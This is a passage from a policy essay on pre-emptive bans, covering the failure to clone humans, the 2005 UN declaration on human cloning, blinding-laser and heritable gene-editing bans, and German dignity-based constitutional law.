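Much of the United States had no ban on reproductive cloning, and it had skilled embryologists, private fertility clinics and wealthy customers. Cloners should have gone to work there if criminal bans were the main thing stopping them, but no verified clone appeared. A national criminal ban was therefore not necessary to prevent cloning, at least with the technology of the past three decades. The FDA's letter, the state bans and the risk of lawsuits may all have deterred people, so the American case does not show that law had no effect.

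Technical difficulty probably explains more. Dolly was the only lamb from 29 transferred embryos, and primates proved harder. In 2010 Mitalipov's team reported a cloned monkey pregnancy with a detectable heartbeat, but it ended in miscarriage after 81 days. In 2018 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shanghai announced the first successful primate clones from somatic cells, two healthy macaques. They had transferred 79 embryos, made from the cells of a fetus, to 21 surrogates. With cells from adult monkeys, the more relevant case for copying a living person, they transferred 181 embryos to 42 surrogates, and the only two infants born alive soon died.

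In 2019 the Shanghai institute reported five clones of a gene-edited macaque from 325 embryos and 65 surrogates. In 2024 it reported a healthy cloned rhesus monkey after transferring only 11 embryos to seven surrogates. The team had replaced the cells that would form the clone's placenta with cells from an ordinary embryo. One birth is too few to establish a success rate, but the experiment suggests that a faulty placenta causes many of the failures and that researchers can prevent some of them.

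Low success rates do not always stop doctors. Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe made about a hundred embryo transfers before the first IVF birth in 1978. Their patients risked little more than disappointment, but a cloner would need dozens of women to accept a high chance of miscarriage or of having a child who dies soon after birth.

Karpf puts more weight on careers and money. A university team that cloned a child in secret would have to deceive its ethics board and falsify its annual reports, and every member would risk dismissal for a procedure that would probably fail. This argument is persuasive for universities, but less so for Antinori and Zavos, who worked in private practice. There is also a counterexample in gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court found that his team had forged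 ethical approval documents, and sent him to prison for three years. The threat of disgrace did not deter him from using a technique that was cheap and fairly reliable, so it may deter people from cloning mainly because they expect to fail.

Karpf argues that private investors accept risk but avoid basic research, whose prospects nobody can estimate. Congress had stopped funding research that creates or destroys embryos even before Clinton's 1997 funding ban, yet American IVF grew into an industry without federal support for embryo research. In 2004 California committed $3 billion over ten years to stem cell research, including research cloning. The National Institutes of Health awarded more than three dozen grants for work related to primate cloning between 1991 and 2004. Money was available for much of the science that reproductive cloning would need, but hardly anyone funded efforts to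 make cloned human pregnancies work.

Weak demand helps explain that. Most infertile people who want a genetically related child have easier options. Since the 1990s, doctors have been able to inject a single sperm into an egg, which lets many men with very few sperm become fathers. Cloning would mainly attract people with no eggs or sperm and people who want to copy a particular person, such as a child who has died. Grieving pet owners do pay companies tens of thousands of dollars for cloned dogs and cats, so the wish to copy a lost companion is real. But they don't have to carry the pregnancies or worry about raising a disabled child.

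The most likely explanation is that cloning a person was too difficult and dangerous for the few who wanted it, while law, professional rules and the lack of funding added further obstacles. The bans in Britain, France and Japan have held, but they have not yet had to stop a safe procedure that many people wanted.

### Cloned bodies without brains

Organ transplants could create a much larger demand. In March 2026 R3 Bio, a start-up in Richmond, California, said it had raised money to grow non-sentient monkey "organ sacks" as an alternative to animal testing. On 30 March MIT Technology Review reported that the company had also pitched brainless human clones, with the eventual aim of giving people new bodies. Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) notes that the company later commented on the coverage without saying whether it was accurate.

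The Stanford bioethicist Hank Greely, quoted in Wired's *A Billionaire-Backed Startup Wants to Grow 'Organ Sacks' to Replace Animal Testing* (2026), thought most people would accept that a body without any brain cannot feel pain. He still expected a strong "yuck factor" and said the idea might never work.

The main dignity arguments against cloning would not apply to such a body. If it could never have thoughts or wishes, there would be no child for a parent to dominate and nobody whose future someone else had designed. An opponent would have to argue that dignity also protects human bodies that have never belonged to a person, or that growing them would change how people treat one another, which is a prediction about harm.

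Existing laws would apply unevenly to the cloning of a body without a brain. In Britain, placing the cloned embryo in a woman would be a crime whether or not it could develop a brain, while in Canada the crime would be creating the embryo. French prosecutors would have to persuade a court that a brainless body is a "child". The same question could arise in California, whose ban covers cloning to produce children. Japan's criminal ban would cover a pregnancy in a woman or an animal, but not a body grown in an artificial womb.

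## The 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning

A national ban leaves cloning legal in countries that have no law against it. In August 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to address this with a binding treaty against reproductive cloning, which almost every government said it wanted to outlaw. After three and a half years of negotiation, the Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration whose operative paragraphs do not mention reproductive cloning by name.

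### The narrow treaty and the wide one

France and Germany had already prohibited research cloning at home, but they left it out of their proposal. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, they thought governments would never agree about research cloning, and that a treaty on the easier question would set a precedent for harder ones. Each country could still have banned or permitted research cloning. The two governments hoped that the United States, which wanted to ban both kinds, would state its objections and then let the treaty pass.

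Instead, American diplomats lobbied against it. By autumn 2002 about 40 countries wanted the treaty to cover research cloning, enough to prevent a consensus. Arsanjani (2006), in *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning*, counts ten countries that had sponsored the original resolution and later opposed its approach, including Italy, Spain, Nigeria and Uganda. Early in 2003 the German parliament told its diplomats to change position, because many members thought a treaty that didn't mention research cloning would imply approval of it.

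By that autumn governments could choose between two drafts, and the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* lists the sponsors of each. Costa Rica, the United States and 43 others wanted to negotiate a ban on all human cloning. Belgium, Britain, China, Japan and ten others wanted a treaty that would ban reproductive cloning and require each state to control research cloning through a ban, a moratorium or regulation.

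On 6 November 2003, Iran, acting for the 57-country Organization of the Islamic Conference, asked the Assembly's legal committee to postpone the question for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. Governments' views on cloning did not fully determine how they voted. France and Germany voted with Britain to postpone because they feared that talks begun without agreement on their purpose would do more harm than good. Uganda belonged to the Islamic bloc but had also sponsored the total ban, and it voted against the delay. The United Nations summary of the meeting records that Nigeria's delegate asked what was "magical" about two years, since the committee had already postponed the matter for one.

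In December the full Assembly cut the delay to one year. Aschwanden reports in *UN to vote on cloning in one year, not two* that the United States and Costa Rica had planned to force a vote there on their treaty, but apparently found they lacked enough support.

### Why supporters of a total ban held out

According to the United Nations record, Indonesia's delegate told the committee in October 2004 that all states wanted a binding ban on reproductive cloning, but that no other issue was so divisive. States could agree on this goal and still be divided because supporters of a ban on all human cloning would not accept a ban on reproductive cloning alone. The same dispute kept the US Congress from passing a federal ban.

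Their main reason was that research cloning destroys the embryo, which they regarded as a human life. Costa Rica's ambassador, Bruno Stagno Ugarte, made this argument in a speech that C-Fam's *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms* quotes approvingly. C-Fam is an anti-abortion group that lobbies at the UN. On this view, a treaty that banned only cloned births would still let scientists create human lives and destroy them.

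The Holy See, which can speak at the UN but not vote, opposed leaving research cloning to national law. It argued that human rights depend on a common understanding of what a human being is, so the world could not have different rules for embryos in different places. This is an answer only for people who already accept that the embryo has human rights.

Other arguments did not depend on the embryo's status. Research cloning needs human eggs, and Nigeria's delegate warned that women in poor countries would be exploited as suppliers. Britain's delegate replied that a national stem cell bank could grow and share cells from fairly few lines, so researchers would not need a new cloned embryo for every patient.

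Supporters of a total ban also had tactical reasons to hold out. Laboratories were starting to clone embryos, while reproductive cloning remained hypothetical and many countries had already banned it. They thought they had a majority and that more countries would join them once serious talks began. A narrow treaty would probably have satisfied governments that mainly worried about cloned babies, which would have removed much of the pressure to negotiate about embryos.

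This plan was weak because a UN majority can approve a treaty's text but cannot bind a country that refuses to join. The countries that allowed research cloning, such as Britain and China, were the least likely to sign. Under the Franco-German proposal, a government could have joined the treaty, kept its own ban on research cloning and campaigned for a second treaty. Holding out prevented a treaty on reproductive cloning without stopping research cloning in any country that wanted it.

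Supporters of research cloning also hardened their position, and some reportedly threatened in 2003 to boycott any negotiations intended to restrict it. One possible compromise was to follow the Council of Europe's binding protocol on cloning, which lets each state define "human being" in its own law. Arsanjani reports that supporters of a total ban found this unacceptable.

### From a treaty to a declaration

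When the committee returned to the subject in autumn 2004, the two sides were still deadlocked. On 19 November it avoided another close vote by agreeing to work on a non-binding declaration based on a text from Italy. A working group spent three days the following February trying to agree on the wording but could not find a version that everyone would accept.

The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) lists the amendments Belgium proposed on 18 February 2005 and the votes on them. One amendment added a reminder to the preamble that UNESCO's 1997 declaration had named reproductive cloning as contrary to human dignity. It passed by 59 to 47, with 41 abstentions. The United States and Costa Rica voted against it.

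A more important amendment would have called on states to prohibit reproductive cloning by name, and other forms of cloning only where they violated human dignity. Supporters of a total ban objected that it distinguished cloning for birth from cloning for research and left out the protection of human life. The amendment lost by 52 votes to 55, with 42 abstentions, so the operative text does not explicitly call for a ban on reproductive cloning.

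The committee then approved the declaration by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions. Many Islamic countries abstained because they had wanted a consensus. On 8 March the General Assembly adopted it by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted for it.

### Two ways to read "inasmuch as"

In paragraph (b) of the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005), the UN General Assembly asks member states to outlaw "all forms of human cloning inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with the protection of human life.

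In English, "inasmuch as" can mean "because". On that reading, the Assembly declared that all human cloning violates dignity and asked states to ban all of it. The phrase can also mean "to the extent that". In that case, states need only ban the forms of cloning that violate dignity, and each government can decide which those are. A government that does not regard a five-day-old embryo as a human life could license research cloning and still claim to comply. The French and Spanish versions, "dans la mesure où" and "en la medida en que", favour the second reading.

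The second reading also creates a problem for the ban on reproductive cloning. Since the paragraph joins its two tests with "and", a government could argue that it covers only cloning that fails both. Reproductive cloning is meant to produce a living child, so if it became safe, a government could argue that it no longer threatened human life and was therefore not covered. Belgium's addition to the preamble makes that argument hard to defend. Venezuela's delegate still voted against the text in committee because it did not clearly ban reproductive cloning.

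Governments that voted yes disagreed about what they had approved. The American delegate described the declaration as a call to prohibit all human cloning. Russia's delegate also voted for it in committee, but hoped states would allow research cloning where it did not offend dignity. Britain's delegate noted that some countries had relied on the declaration's ambiguity, and said Britain could not in good faith do the same.

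The votes against are also hard to interpret. Norway and Canada voted no even though both prohibited research cloning as well as reproductive cloning. Norway's delegate saw no merit in a non-binding text, and Canada's feared that the vote had deepened the division. It would therefore be a mistake to count the 84 countries that voted yes as opponents of research cloning and the 34 that voted no as its supporters.

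The preamble mentions medical and psychological dangers, but paragraph (b) does not depend on them, so the declaration is dignity-based as well as symbolic.

### What governments did afterwards

Opponents of the declaration immediately said they would ignore it. Britain said it would continue to permit research cloning, and its ambassador mentioned in the Assembly debate more than $2 billion of new public money for biotechnology, including stem cell research. China's delegate said his government was not bound by the declaration and would keep opposing reproductive cloning while strictly controlling research. South Korea's delegate said each state should interpret "human life" for itself and that his country already had strict controls. The Associated Press's *U.N. Divided* (2005) reports that South Korea, Britain and the Netherlands promised to go ahead with therapeutic cloning.

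Supporters hoped the declaration would work through persuasion. Stagno Ugarte spoke of its "undeniable moral and political authority". The American delegate urged countries to pass their own laws, which she thought was the quickest route. The Nigerian delegate wanted the UN to return to a treaty banning every form of cloning.

The declaration asks states to pass legislation "without delay". The main accounts of the negotiations do not name any country that changed its law as a result, and the Center for Genetics and Society judged in 2006 that the declaration was mostly "of little consequence". National laws later became looser in some places and stricter in others. Australia, which had banned both kinds of cloning in 2002, voted for the declaration. In December 2006 its parliament allowed research cloning under licence, but kept a penalty of 15 years in prison for placing a cloned embryo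 in a woman or an animal. UNESCO's *Report of the Working Group of IBC on Human Cloning* (2008) lists this change in a survey of national laws, along with Algeria's ban on all cloning in February 2008. Algeria had abstained in 2005. Its ban fits what the declaration asked for, but it came three years later, in a law about the country's research programme, and the timing alone does not show that the declaration influenced it.

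### Attempts to revive the treaty

In 2007 the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching body, published *Is Human Reproductive Cloning Inevitable*. The study considered options ranging from a ban on all cloning research to a ban on reproductive cloning with research permitted for ten years. The option it considered most politically realistic was a binding ban on reproductive cloning that left states free to allow controlled research. Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences* reports that the study also recommended that governments prepare to protect cloned people from abuse and discrimination if they could not agree on such a ban.

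The barrister Brendan Tobin said in Leahy's *Reproductive Cloning Could Be "Inevitable"* (2007) that human clones were "absolutely inevitable" and would probably arrive soon. Nearly two decades later, no human clone has been verified. Tobin also predicted that agreement against reproductive cloning would weaken as the technique improved, making a treaty harder to get. Leahy's article attributes the agreement mostly to fear of deformed or sick children, and only partly to moral and religious objections. If that is right, many governments that condemned cloning in the name of dignity were really supporting a ban based on risk.

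The study prompted UNESCO to try again. Its International Bioethics Committee, a body of independent experts, set up a working group in 2008. The group thought that arguing about the embryo's moral status would never lead to consensus, so it proposed a binding ban on reproductive cloning alone. This was essentially what France and Germany had wanted in 2001.

Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, followed what happened next, partly by attending the meetings. Government representatives feared a repeat of the quarrel in New York, and in 2009 the experts backed down and recommended more dialogue. In 2010 the experts again asked for a convention or a moratorium. The American delegation was puzzled to find the idea "back on the table", and Germany and Brazil also preferred to leave things as they were. One expert asked why they thought a treaty was premature in 2010 when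 they had thought it timely in 2001.

By 2011 the experts disagreed, and some doubted that the ethical case against reproductive cloning was strong enough. Several wanted a vote on the working group's statement. The chair refused because the committee had always decided by consensus, and UNESCO dropped the matter.

The chair blamed the dispute over the embryo, which he thought would always prevent agreement. Langlois puts more weight on how UNESCO ran its discussions. Requiring consensus gave every member a veto, and the public session on cloning in 2011 lasted little more than an hour. She notes that the UN also failed twice to agree on rules for business and human rights before succeeding in 2011, after a long process of site visits, consultation and trials. For cloning, she recommends workshops, shared examples of national law and voluntary pledges like those countries made under the 2015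 Paris Agreement on climate change. These would at least help governments that have no cloning law and want a model.

The veto explains the outcome at UNESCO in 2011 better than it explains the earlier failure in New York, where the legal committee settled its disputes by majority vote. Later events at UNESCO suggest that procedure was not the only obstacle. In 2015, after UNESCO had extended its discussions, the experts again recommended a binding ban on reproductive cloning, and this time the committee of government representatives called their recommendations "pertinent and timely". UNESCO still did not start drafting a treaty, and the experts' programme for 2016 and 2017 did not mention cloning. Governments probably saw little urgency, since nobody had cloned a person and many countries already had their own bans.

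## Bans made before a technology works or pays

Legislators outlawed human cloning before anyone could do it. A pre-emptive ban like this, adopted before a technology works or earns money, is easy to pass. A government that outlaws an established trade faces opposition from the companies that profit from it and the customers who rely on it, and may have to compensate some of them. In 2001 there was no cloning industry to compensate, no patient had to give up a treatment, and no country feared leaving a lucrative market to a rival that was already ahead.

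A ban that is politically easy to pass can still prevent large benefits. The people who would benefit from a technology in twenty years rarely know it yet, and some have not been born, so they don't object.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily redirect a technology while it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was lead in petrol. Refineries and car engines already depended on it when the evidence of harm became strong.

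Collingridge doubted that forecasts would ever be good enough, and preferred technologies whose mistakes are quick to spot and easy to correct. He did not conclude that governments should ban technologies early. His advice can count for or against a pre-emptive ban. Repealing an ordinary statute may be easier than withdrawing a technology that millions of people use, but a ban also prevents much of the experience that would show whether it was a mistake.

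A dignity-based ban seems to escape the dilemma only in part. If making a child to a chosen design is wrong in itself, legislators in 1997 did not need a forecast to know that. But they still had to decide whether the wrong was serious enough to justify a rule without exceptions, and that depends partly on who would gain from an exception and how much.

Some proposals to ban superintelligence call for acting early because a ban would be harder to enforce later. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that enforcement will become harder as AI chips spread and AI speeds up its own development. They concede that bans "are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies", but make an exception for superintelligence because they think it could cause human extinction.

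### Restrained or merely untested

A ban restrains people if someone able and willing to do what it forbids holds back or goes elsewhere because of it. If nobody has had a reason to break it, the ban is untested. Either kind of ban may have no violations, so their absence is poor evidence of restraint. Cancelled projects, redesigned products, moves abroad and money spent on lobbying for repeal are better evidence. There is little of it for the cloning bans, and more for the bans on blinding lasers and genetically edited babies.

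### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and a few were developing portable lasers that could damage eyes. Sweden and Switzerland had been pressing for a ban since 1986. On 13 October 1995 governments meeting in Vienna adopted a ban on blinding lasers as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. The International Committee of the Red Cross described it as the first time since 1868, when states renounced exploding bullets, that states had banned a weapon of military interest before using it in battle.

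The protocol forbids the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, even if that is only one of their combat functions. It protects the naked eye and the eye behind ordinary glasses. States that join may not transfer such weapons to anyone. The protocol defines permanent blindness as a seriously disabling loss of sight with no prospect of recovery, and sets the threshold at vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes open.

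The protocol still allows armies to use laser rangefinders and guidance systems, and to attack enemy sensors with lasers even if someone is blinded as a side effect, though they must take feasible precautions. They may also use dazzlers, which briefly overwhelm a person's vision. The protocol covers only unmagnified sight, so a soldier looking through binoculars has little protection. It also does not forbid states to develop or stockpile blinding weapons. The Red Cross had wanted to outlaw deliberate blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the device, but governments would not accept so broad a rule.

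They accepted the narrower rule partly because they gave up little by doing so. Blinding an enemy soldier had few advantages over shooting him, and the protocol still allowed the lasers that armies already depended on for aiming. Portable blinding weapons were also likely to be cheap, so rich countries had reason to fear that insurgents would one day use them against their pilots. Campaigners such as Human Rights Watch warned that future wars would send home large numbers of blinded soldiers.

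The safety test does not fit this ban well, because a weapon designed to blind people cannot be made safe. The parent convention is based on an older rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Supporters of the protocol objected to a specific and certain harm, arguing that lifelong blindness goes far beyond what an army needs to put a soldier out of action. The protocol does not mention dignity, though one could also argue that deliberate blinding violates the victim's dignity.

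More than a hundred states have joined the protocol, including the United States, Russia and China, and nobody has confirmed that a weapon it forbids has been used in war. Two developers also showed some signs of restraint. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser for use against optical sights, but cancelled the project in October 1995. The Chinese arms maker Norinco was advertising a portable laser that year, the ZM-87, which could injure eyes two or three kilometres away. It reportedly stopped making the weapon in about 2000.

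Disputes since then have mostly concerned lasers that do not blind permanently. In 2018 the United States accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of pointing lasers at its aircraft and causing minor eye injuries to two airmen. In 2023 the Philippines said a Chinese coastguard ship had temporarily blinded some of its sailors. China denied both accusations. Neither incident clearly broke the protocol, even as the accusers described it. The ban has held, but it has not yet been tested in a war that a losing army could have won with blinding lasers.

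### Genetically edited babies

Heritable genome editing has put more pressure on pre-emptive bans, because the technology arrived after many of them were adopted. CRISPR, an editing tool introduced in 2012, uses a guide molecule to direct a cutting enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. When the cell repairs the cut, it may disable or alter the gene. Edits to a patient's blood cells are not inherited, but an edit to an early embryo can reach every cell, including future eggs or sperm, so the child may pass it on.

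Germany made it a crime in 1990 to alter inherited DNA, and the treaty Annas and colleagues drafted in 2002 covered inheritable changes as well as cloning. A survey reposted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) counted 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions, and none that explicitly permitted it. Annas and colleagues cite the biophysicist Gregory Stock's prediction that a treaty would be unenforceable because every country would have an economic incentive to defect and capture the market, but no government had openly tried to do so by 2021.

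#### China after He Jiankui

The first known defector was an individual scientist, He Jiankui of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. In 2018 he edited embryos from couples in which the man had HIV, aiming to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of the virus need to enter cells. The couples did not need this, because clinics could already wash sperm to avoid infecting the child. The edits in the resulting twin girls did not match the natural mutation that gives some people resistance, and nobody has shown that the twins are protected.

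Chinese guidelines had forbidden such pregnancies since 2003, but without a clear criminal penalty. An op-ed reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society describes the law as "ill defined at the time" and notes that the court convicted He under a broad statute on illegal medical practice. The court fined him 3 million yuan on top of his three-year sentence, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*.

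China then amended its criminal code. BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* reports that the new offence covers placing an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal. Reproductive cloning, previously banned only by ministerial regulation, thus became a crime because of a scandal that did not involve cloning. The offence is listed among crimes against public health, which suggests a concern with risk more than dignity.

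#### The American spending rule

No US statute makes it a crime to create a gene-edited baby. Instead, since December 2015, Congress has attached a rule to the bills that fund the FDA. Normally, anyone who wants to test a new drug or biological product on people submits an application to the agency and may begin after 30 days unless it objects. The rule forbids the FDA to acknowledge an application involving an embryo with a heritable genetic modification and treats the application as never received, so the 30 days never start. A doctor who went ahead anyway would break federal law by giving patients an unapproved drug, as a Japanese expert panel explains in *議論の整理* (2025), published by Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare.

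The House committee that added the rule cited both unknown side effects and ethical concerns. The rule is formally a moratorium, because it lapses if Congress leaves it out of the next spending bill. But a company cannot get it lifted by proving to the FDA that editing is safe, since the agency may not review the evidence. The rule therefore works much like a dignity-based ban, even though its justification is largely based on risk. It has also been easy to renew, because legislators who might not vote for it separately still have to fund the government.

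#### The call for ten years

In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They were the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy. They argued mainly that the technique was unsafe and that few patients needed it, but they also raised ethical objections. The ten-year term is a guess at how long the research will take and is not based on dignity.

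Even a pre-emptive ban can affect the interests of an existing industry. Many members of the organisations that made the call edit the cells of existing patients, a form of medicine that British regulators first approved in 2023. A scandal over edited babies could damage their business, so they had a commercial reason to support the ban.

#### Japan's 2026 law

Japan passed its law almost eight years after He Jiankui's announcement. Until then it had relied on research guidelines without criminal penalties and on a professional society's rule that bound only its members. The expert panel worried that Japan's many fertility clinics might offer editing as a treatment, because it is not technically very difficult.

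Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* reports that Japan's upper house approved the bill on 17 July 2026. Anyone who places an edited embryo in a woman or an animal faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to ¥10 million, or both, the same maximum as in the 2000 cloning law. Scientists may still edit embryos for basic research, but they must submit a plan and wait 60 days, during which the government can order changes or stop the project. The law takes effect on 24 July 2027.

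Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare outlined the new bill in *ヒトゲノム編集胚等の取扱いの規制に関する法律案要綱*. The outline lists the safety of human life and body and the sound development of science as the bill's aims, whereas the cloning law puts human dignity first. It justifies the ban by the danger of unpredictable genetic changes and their effects on later generations. Jiji Press, however, describes the new law as a measure against parents who want to choose a child's appearance. The government must review the new law within five years of its taking effect.

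The panel warned that the editing enzyme may cut similar DNA elsewhere in the genome or cause large rearrangements at the intended site. An embryo may also end up with a mixture of edited and unedited cells, which makes testing unreliable. The panel separately discussed moral objections, including eugenics, unequal access, and the view that society should make room for people with genetic vulnerabilities instead of deciding not to pass those genes on.

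Dignity does appear in a non-binding resolution that legislators attached to the new law, which bases its ban on risk. According to *ヒトゲノム編集胚等の取扱いの規制に関する法律について* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, the legislators asked officials to respect human dignity when they run the system, to keep studying whether to allow pregnancies from edited embryos, and to hear from patients with hereditary diseases and from disabled people. They also asked for a review of the older, dignity-based cloning law because clinics abroad use some techniques that it prohibits, probably a reference to mitochondrial donation.

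#### Companies that want to reconsider

In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company, soon renamed Manhattan Genomics, that would edit embryos to prevent genetic disease. NPR (2025) called it the first company to announce such plans publicly. It also reported that some observers thought the American prohibition could change under the Trump administration, which favoured deregulation. The company stopped work at the end of the year after the founders fell out.

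Tie launched a successor, Origin Genomics, on 19 March 2026. Biopolitical Times' *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, a hostile account, reports that Tie hopes to get round the federal prohibition through state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments. This looks difficult because such laws usually require a first safety trial in people, which the spending rule blocks. Another start-up, Preventive, has looked for sites abroad, including in the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries whose bans allowed exceptions.

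These plans are better evidence of restraint than anything in the history of cloning, because companies rarely spend money to avoid a rule that doesn't affect them. But the companies still face obstacles besides the law. Preventive describes its work as preclinical, and the American scientists who reported more precise editing in June 2026 used embryos they never meant for pregnancy, as Dattaro (2026) notes in *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*.

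Tie told the Guardian that gene editing was unstoppable, a remark that gave Kleeman's *‘There is no way to stop this’* (2026) its title. Richard Seed said much the same about cloning in 1998. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) summarises Origin's more considered argument, that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes can outweigh the risks. This directly answers a ban based on risk, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks nobody may design another person.

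### When the benefits become visible

The medical case for heritable editing is strongest for couples who would pass a serious disease to every child they conceived together, for instance because both partners have cystic fibrosis. Most other at-risk couples can use IVF and have an unaffected embryo transferred after testing, so few couples have a clear medical need for editing. A company that wanted many customers would have to offer lower risks of common diseases, or traits such as height. The objection that designing a child violates dignity is strongest for those uses.

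Once there are patients who could benefit from a technology, officials start to discuss the conditions for permitting it. The Japanese panel has already suggested that editing might count as safe if it caused no more unwanted mutations than occur naturally. It also considered whether patients had any alternative, whether the public accepted the practice, and whether doctors could follow the children throughout their lives. Supporters of a dignity-based ban could still object if such conditions were met, but they would then have to defend a ban that harms identifiable people.

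An older pre-emptive ban failed at this stage. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons. The American delegate William Crozier persuaded them to limit the ban to five years, arguing that they knew too little about the weapon and that a more accurate version might shorten wars. By 1907, when states considered renewing the ban, military aircraft looked much more promising, and Germany, France and Russia did not sign. All three dropped bombs from the air in the First World War.

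Crozier was far too hopeful about bombing, but his argument is still the best one against banning in ignorance. Legislators who act early don't know what they are giving up. If legislators had permanently banned IVF in the early 1970s, when critics thought it reckless, they would have prevented millions of births, and few people would have known what they had lost. An early ban may also stop the research that could justify changing it, as the American spending rule does by blocking trials.

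However, some mistakes are hard to undo. A government can stop clinics from editing more embryos, but it cannot remove an edit from children already born or prevent them from having children. Japan's law addresses part of the problem. It forbids pregnancies, allows laboratory research and requires a review. This works for a ban based on risk, since the research can show whether the danger has fallen. Supporters of a dignity-based ban have less reason to schedule a review and more reason to put the rule where later majorities cannot easily change it, because laboratory research cannot establish whether editing violates dignity.

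## Dignity-based bans in constitutions and European law

Legislators who want a ban to outlast them can try to entrench it, which means placing it where an ordinary majority cannot change it. Germany has entrenched the principle of dignity but left its bans to ordinary statutes. Switzerland wrote several of its bans into the constitution, and European treaties contain a few more. These texts differ greatly in how hard they are to change.

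| Text | Relevant content | What it takes to change or escape it |
|---|---|---|
| German Basic Law, Article 1 | Human dignity is inviolable | Parliament cannot abandon the principle by amendment |
| German Embryo Protection Act and Stem Cell Act | Bans on cloning, egg donation, surrogacy and most uses of embryos | An ordinary majority in parliament |
| Swiss constitution, Article 119 | Bans on cloning, surrogacy, embryo donation and changes to inherited genes | A majority of voters and a majority of cantons |
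| Swiss Reproductive Medicine Act | Ban on egg donation | A majority in both chambers, then a popular vote if 50,000 citizens ask for one |
| EU Charter, Article 3 | Bans on reproductive cloning and on profit from the human body | Agreement of all 27 member states |
| Cloning protocol to the Oviedo Convention | Ban on creating a genetically identical human being | A state may leave on three months' notice |
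| Slovak constitution | Ban on surrogacy agreements, added in 2025 | 90 of the 150 members of parliament |

### Dignity that cannot be weighed

Article 1(1) of the German Basic Law begins "Human dignity shall be inviolable" (in the English text on Legislationline) and requires all state authority to respect and protect it. Parliament has amended the Basic Law more than sixty times, which takes two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the states. But Article 79(3), often called the eternity clause, bars any amendment that affects the principles laid down in Article 1. The drafters remembered 1933, when a two-thirds vote in the Reichstag allowed Hitler's government to make laws without parliament.

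German law allows the state to limit most rights for a good enough reason. Even the right to life has a clause that permits limits by statute, but dignity does not. A case about hijacked aircraft illustrates the difference.

In January 2003 an armed man in a hijacked light aircraft circled Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. With that incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind, Germany's parliament passed an Aviation Security Act that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop it. President Horst Köhler signed the Act but urged the Constitutional Court to review it, according to DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes* (2006). People challenged the Act on the grounds that they flew often and might one day be on such a plane.

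The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the power void, partly on the technical ground that the Basic Law did not then allow the armed forces to use military weapons in disaster relief, and partly because the power violated human dignity. The judges reasoned that a state which shoots down innocent passengers kills them as a means of saving others, and so treats them as mere objects.

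The court then rejected the obvious objections. Boarding a plane is not consent to being shot down, and passengers do not become part of a weapon because a hijacker controls the plane. Their dignity does not depend on how long they have left to live, so it does not matter that they may have only minutes. The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but it may use only constitutional means, and the court's reasoning did not consider how many people the state could save.

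In the same judgment, the court held that the guarantee of dignity did not prevent the air force from shooting down a plane that carried only the attackers. Attackers have dignity too, but the judges held that the state respects a person as a responsible agent when it makes him bear the consequences of an attack he has chosen. Since dignity was not at stake, the court weighed the attackers' lives against those of their intended victims in the ordinary way. So once German judges have found a violation of dignity, they do not balance it against other goods, but they have considerable freedom in deciding what counts as a violation.

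If an embryo outside the body has the same dignity as a person who has been born, no benefit to patients could justify destroying it. If it has only a lesser claim to protection, parliament may weigh that claim against medical research or a couple's wish for a child. Germany's Constitutional Court held in its abortion rulings of 1975 and 1993 that unborn human life has dignity, but both cases concerned pregnancies, and the court has never decided the status of an embryo outside the body.

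### The German statutes

An ordinary German statute, the Embryo Protection Act (Federal Law Gazette, *Act for the Protection of Embryos*, 1990), makes it a crime for a private doctor to clone someone. Article 1 does not do so itself. Parliament passed the act more than five years before Dolly the sheep was born. Section 6 sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for causing an embryo to develop with the same genetic information as another embryo, a foetus, or a living or dead person.

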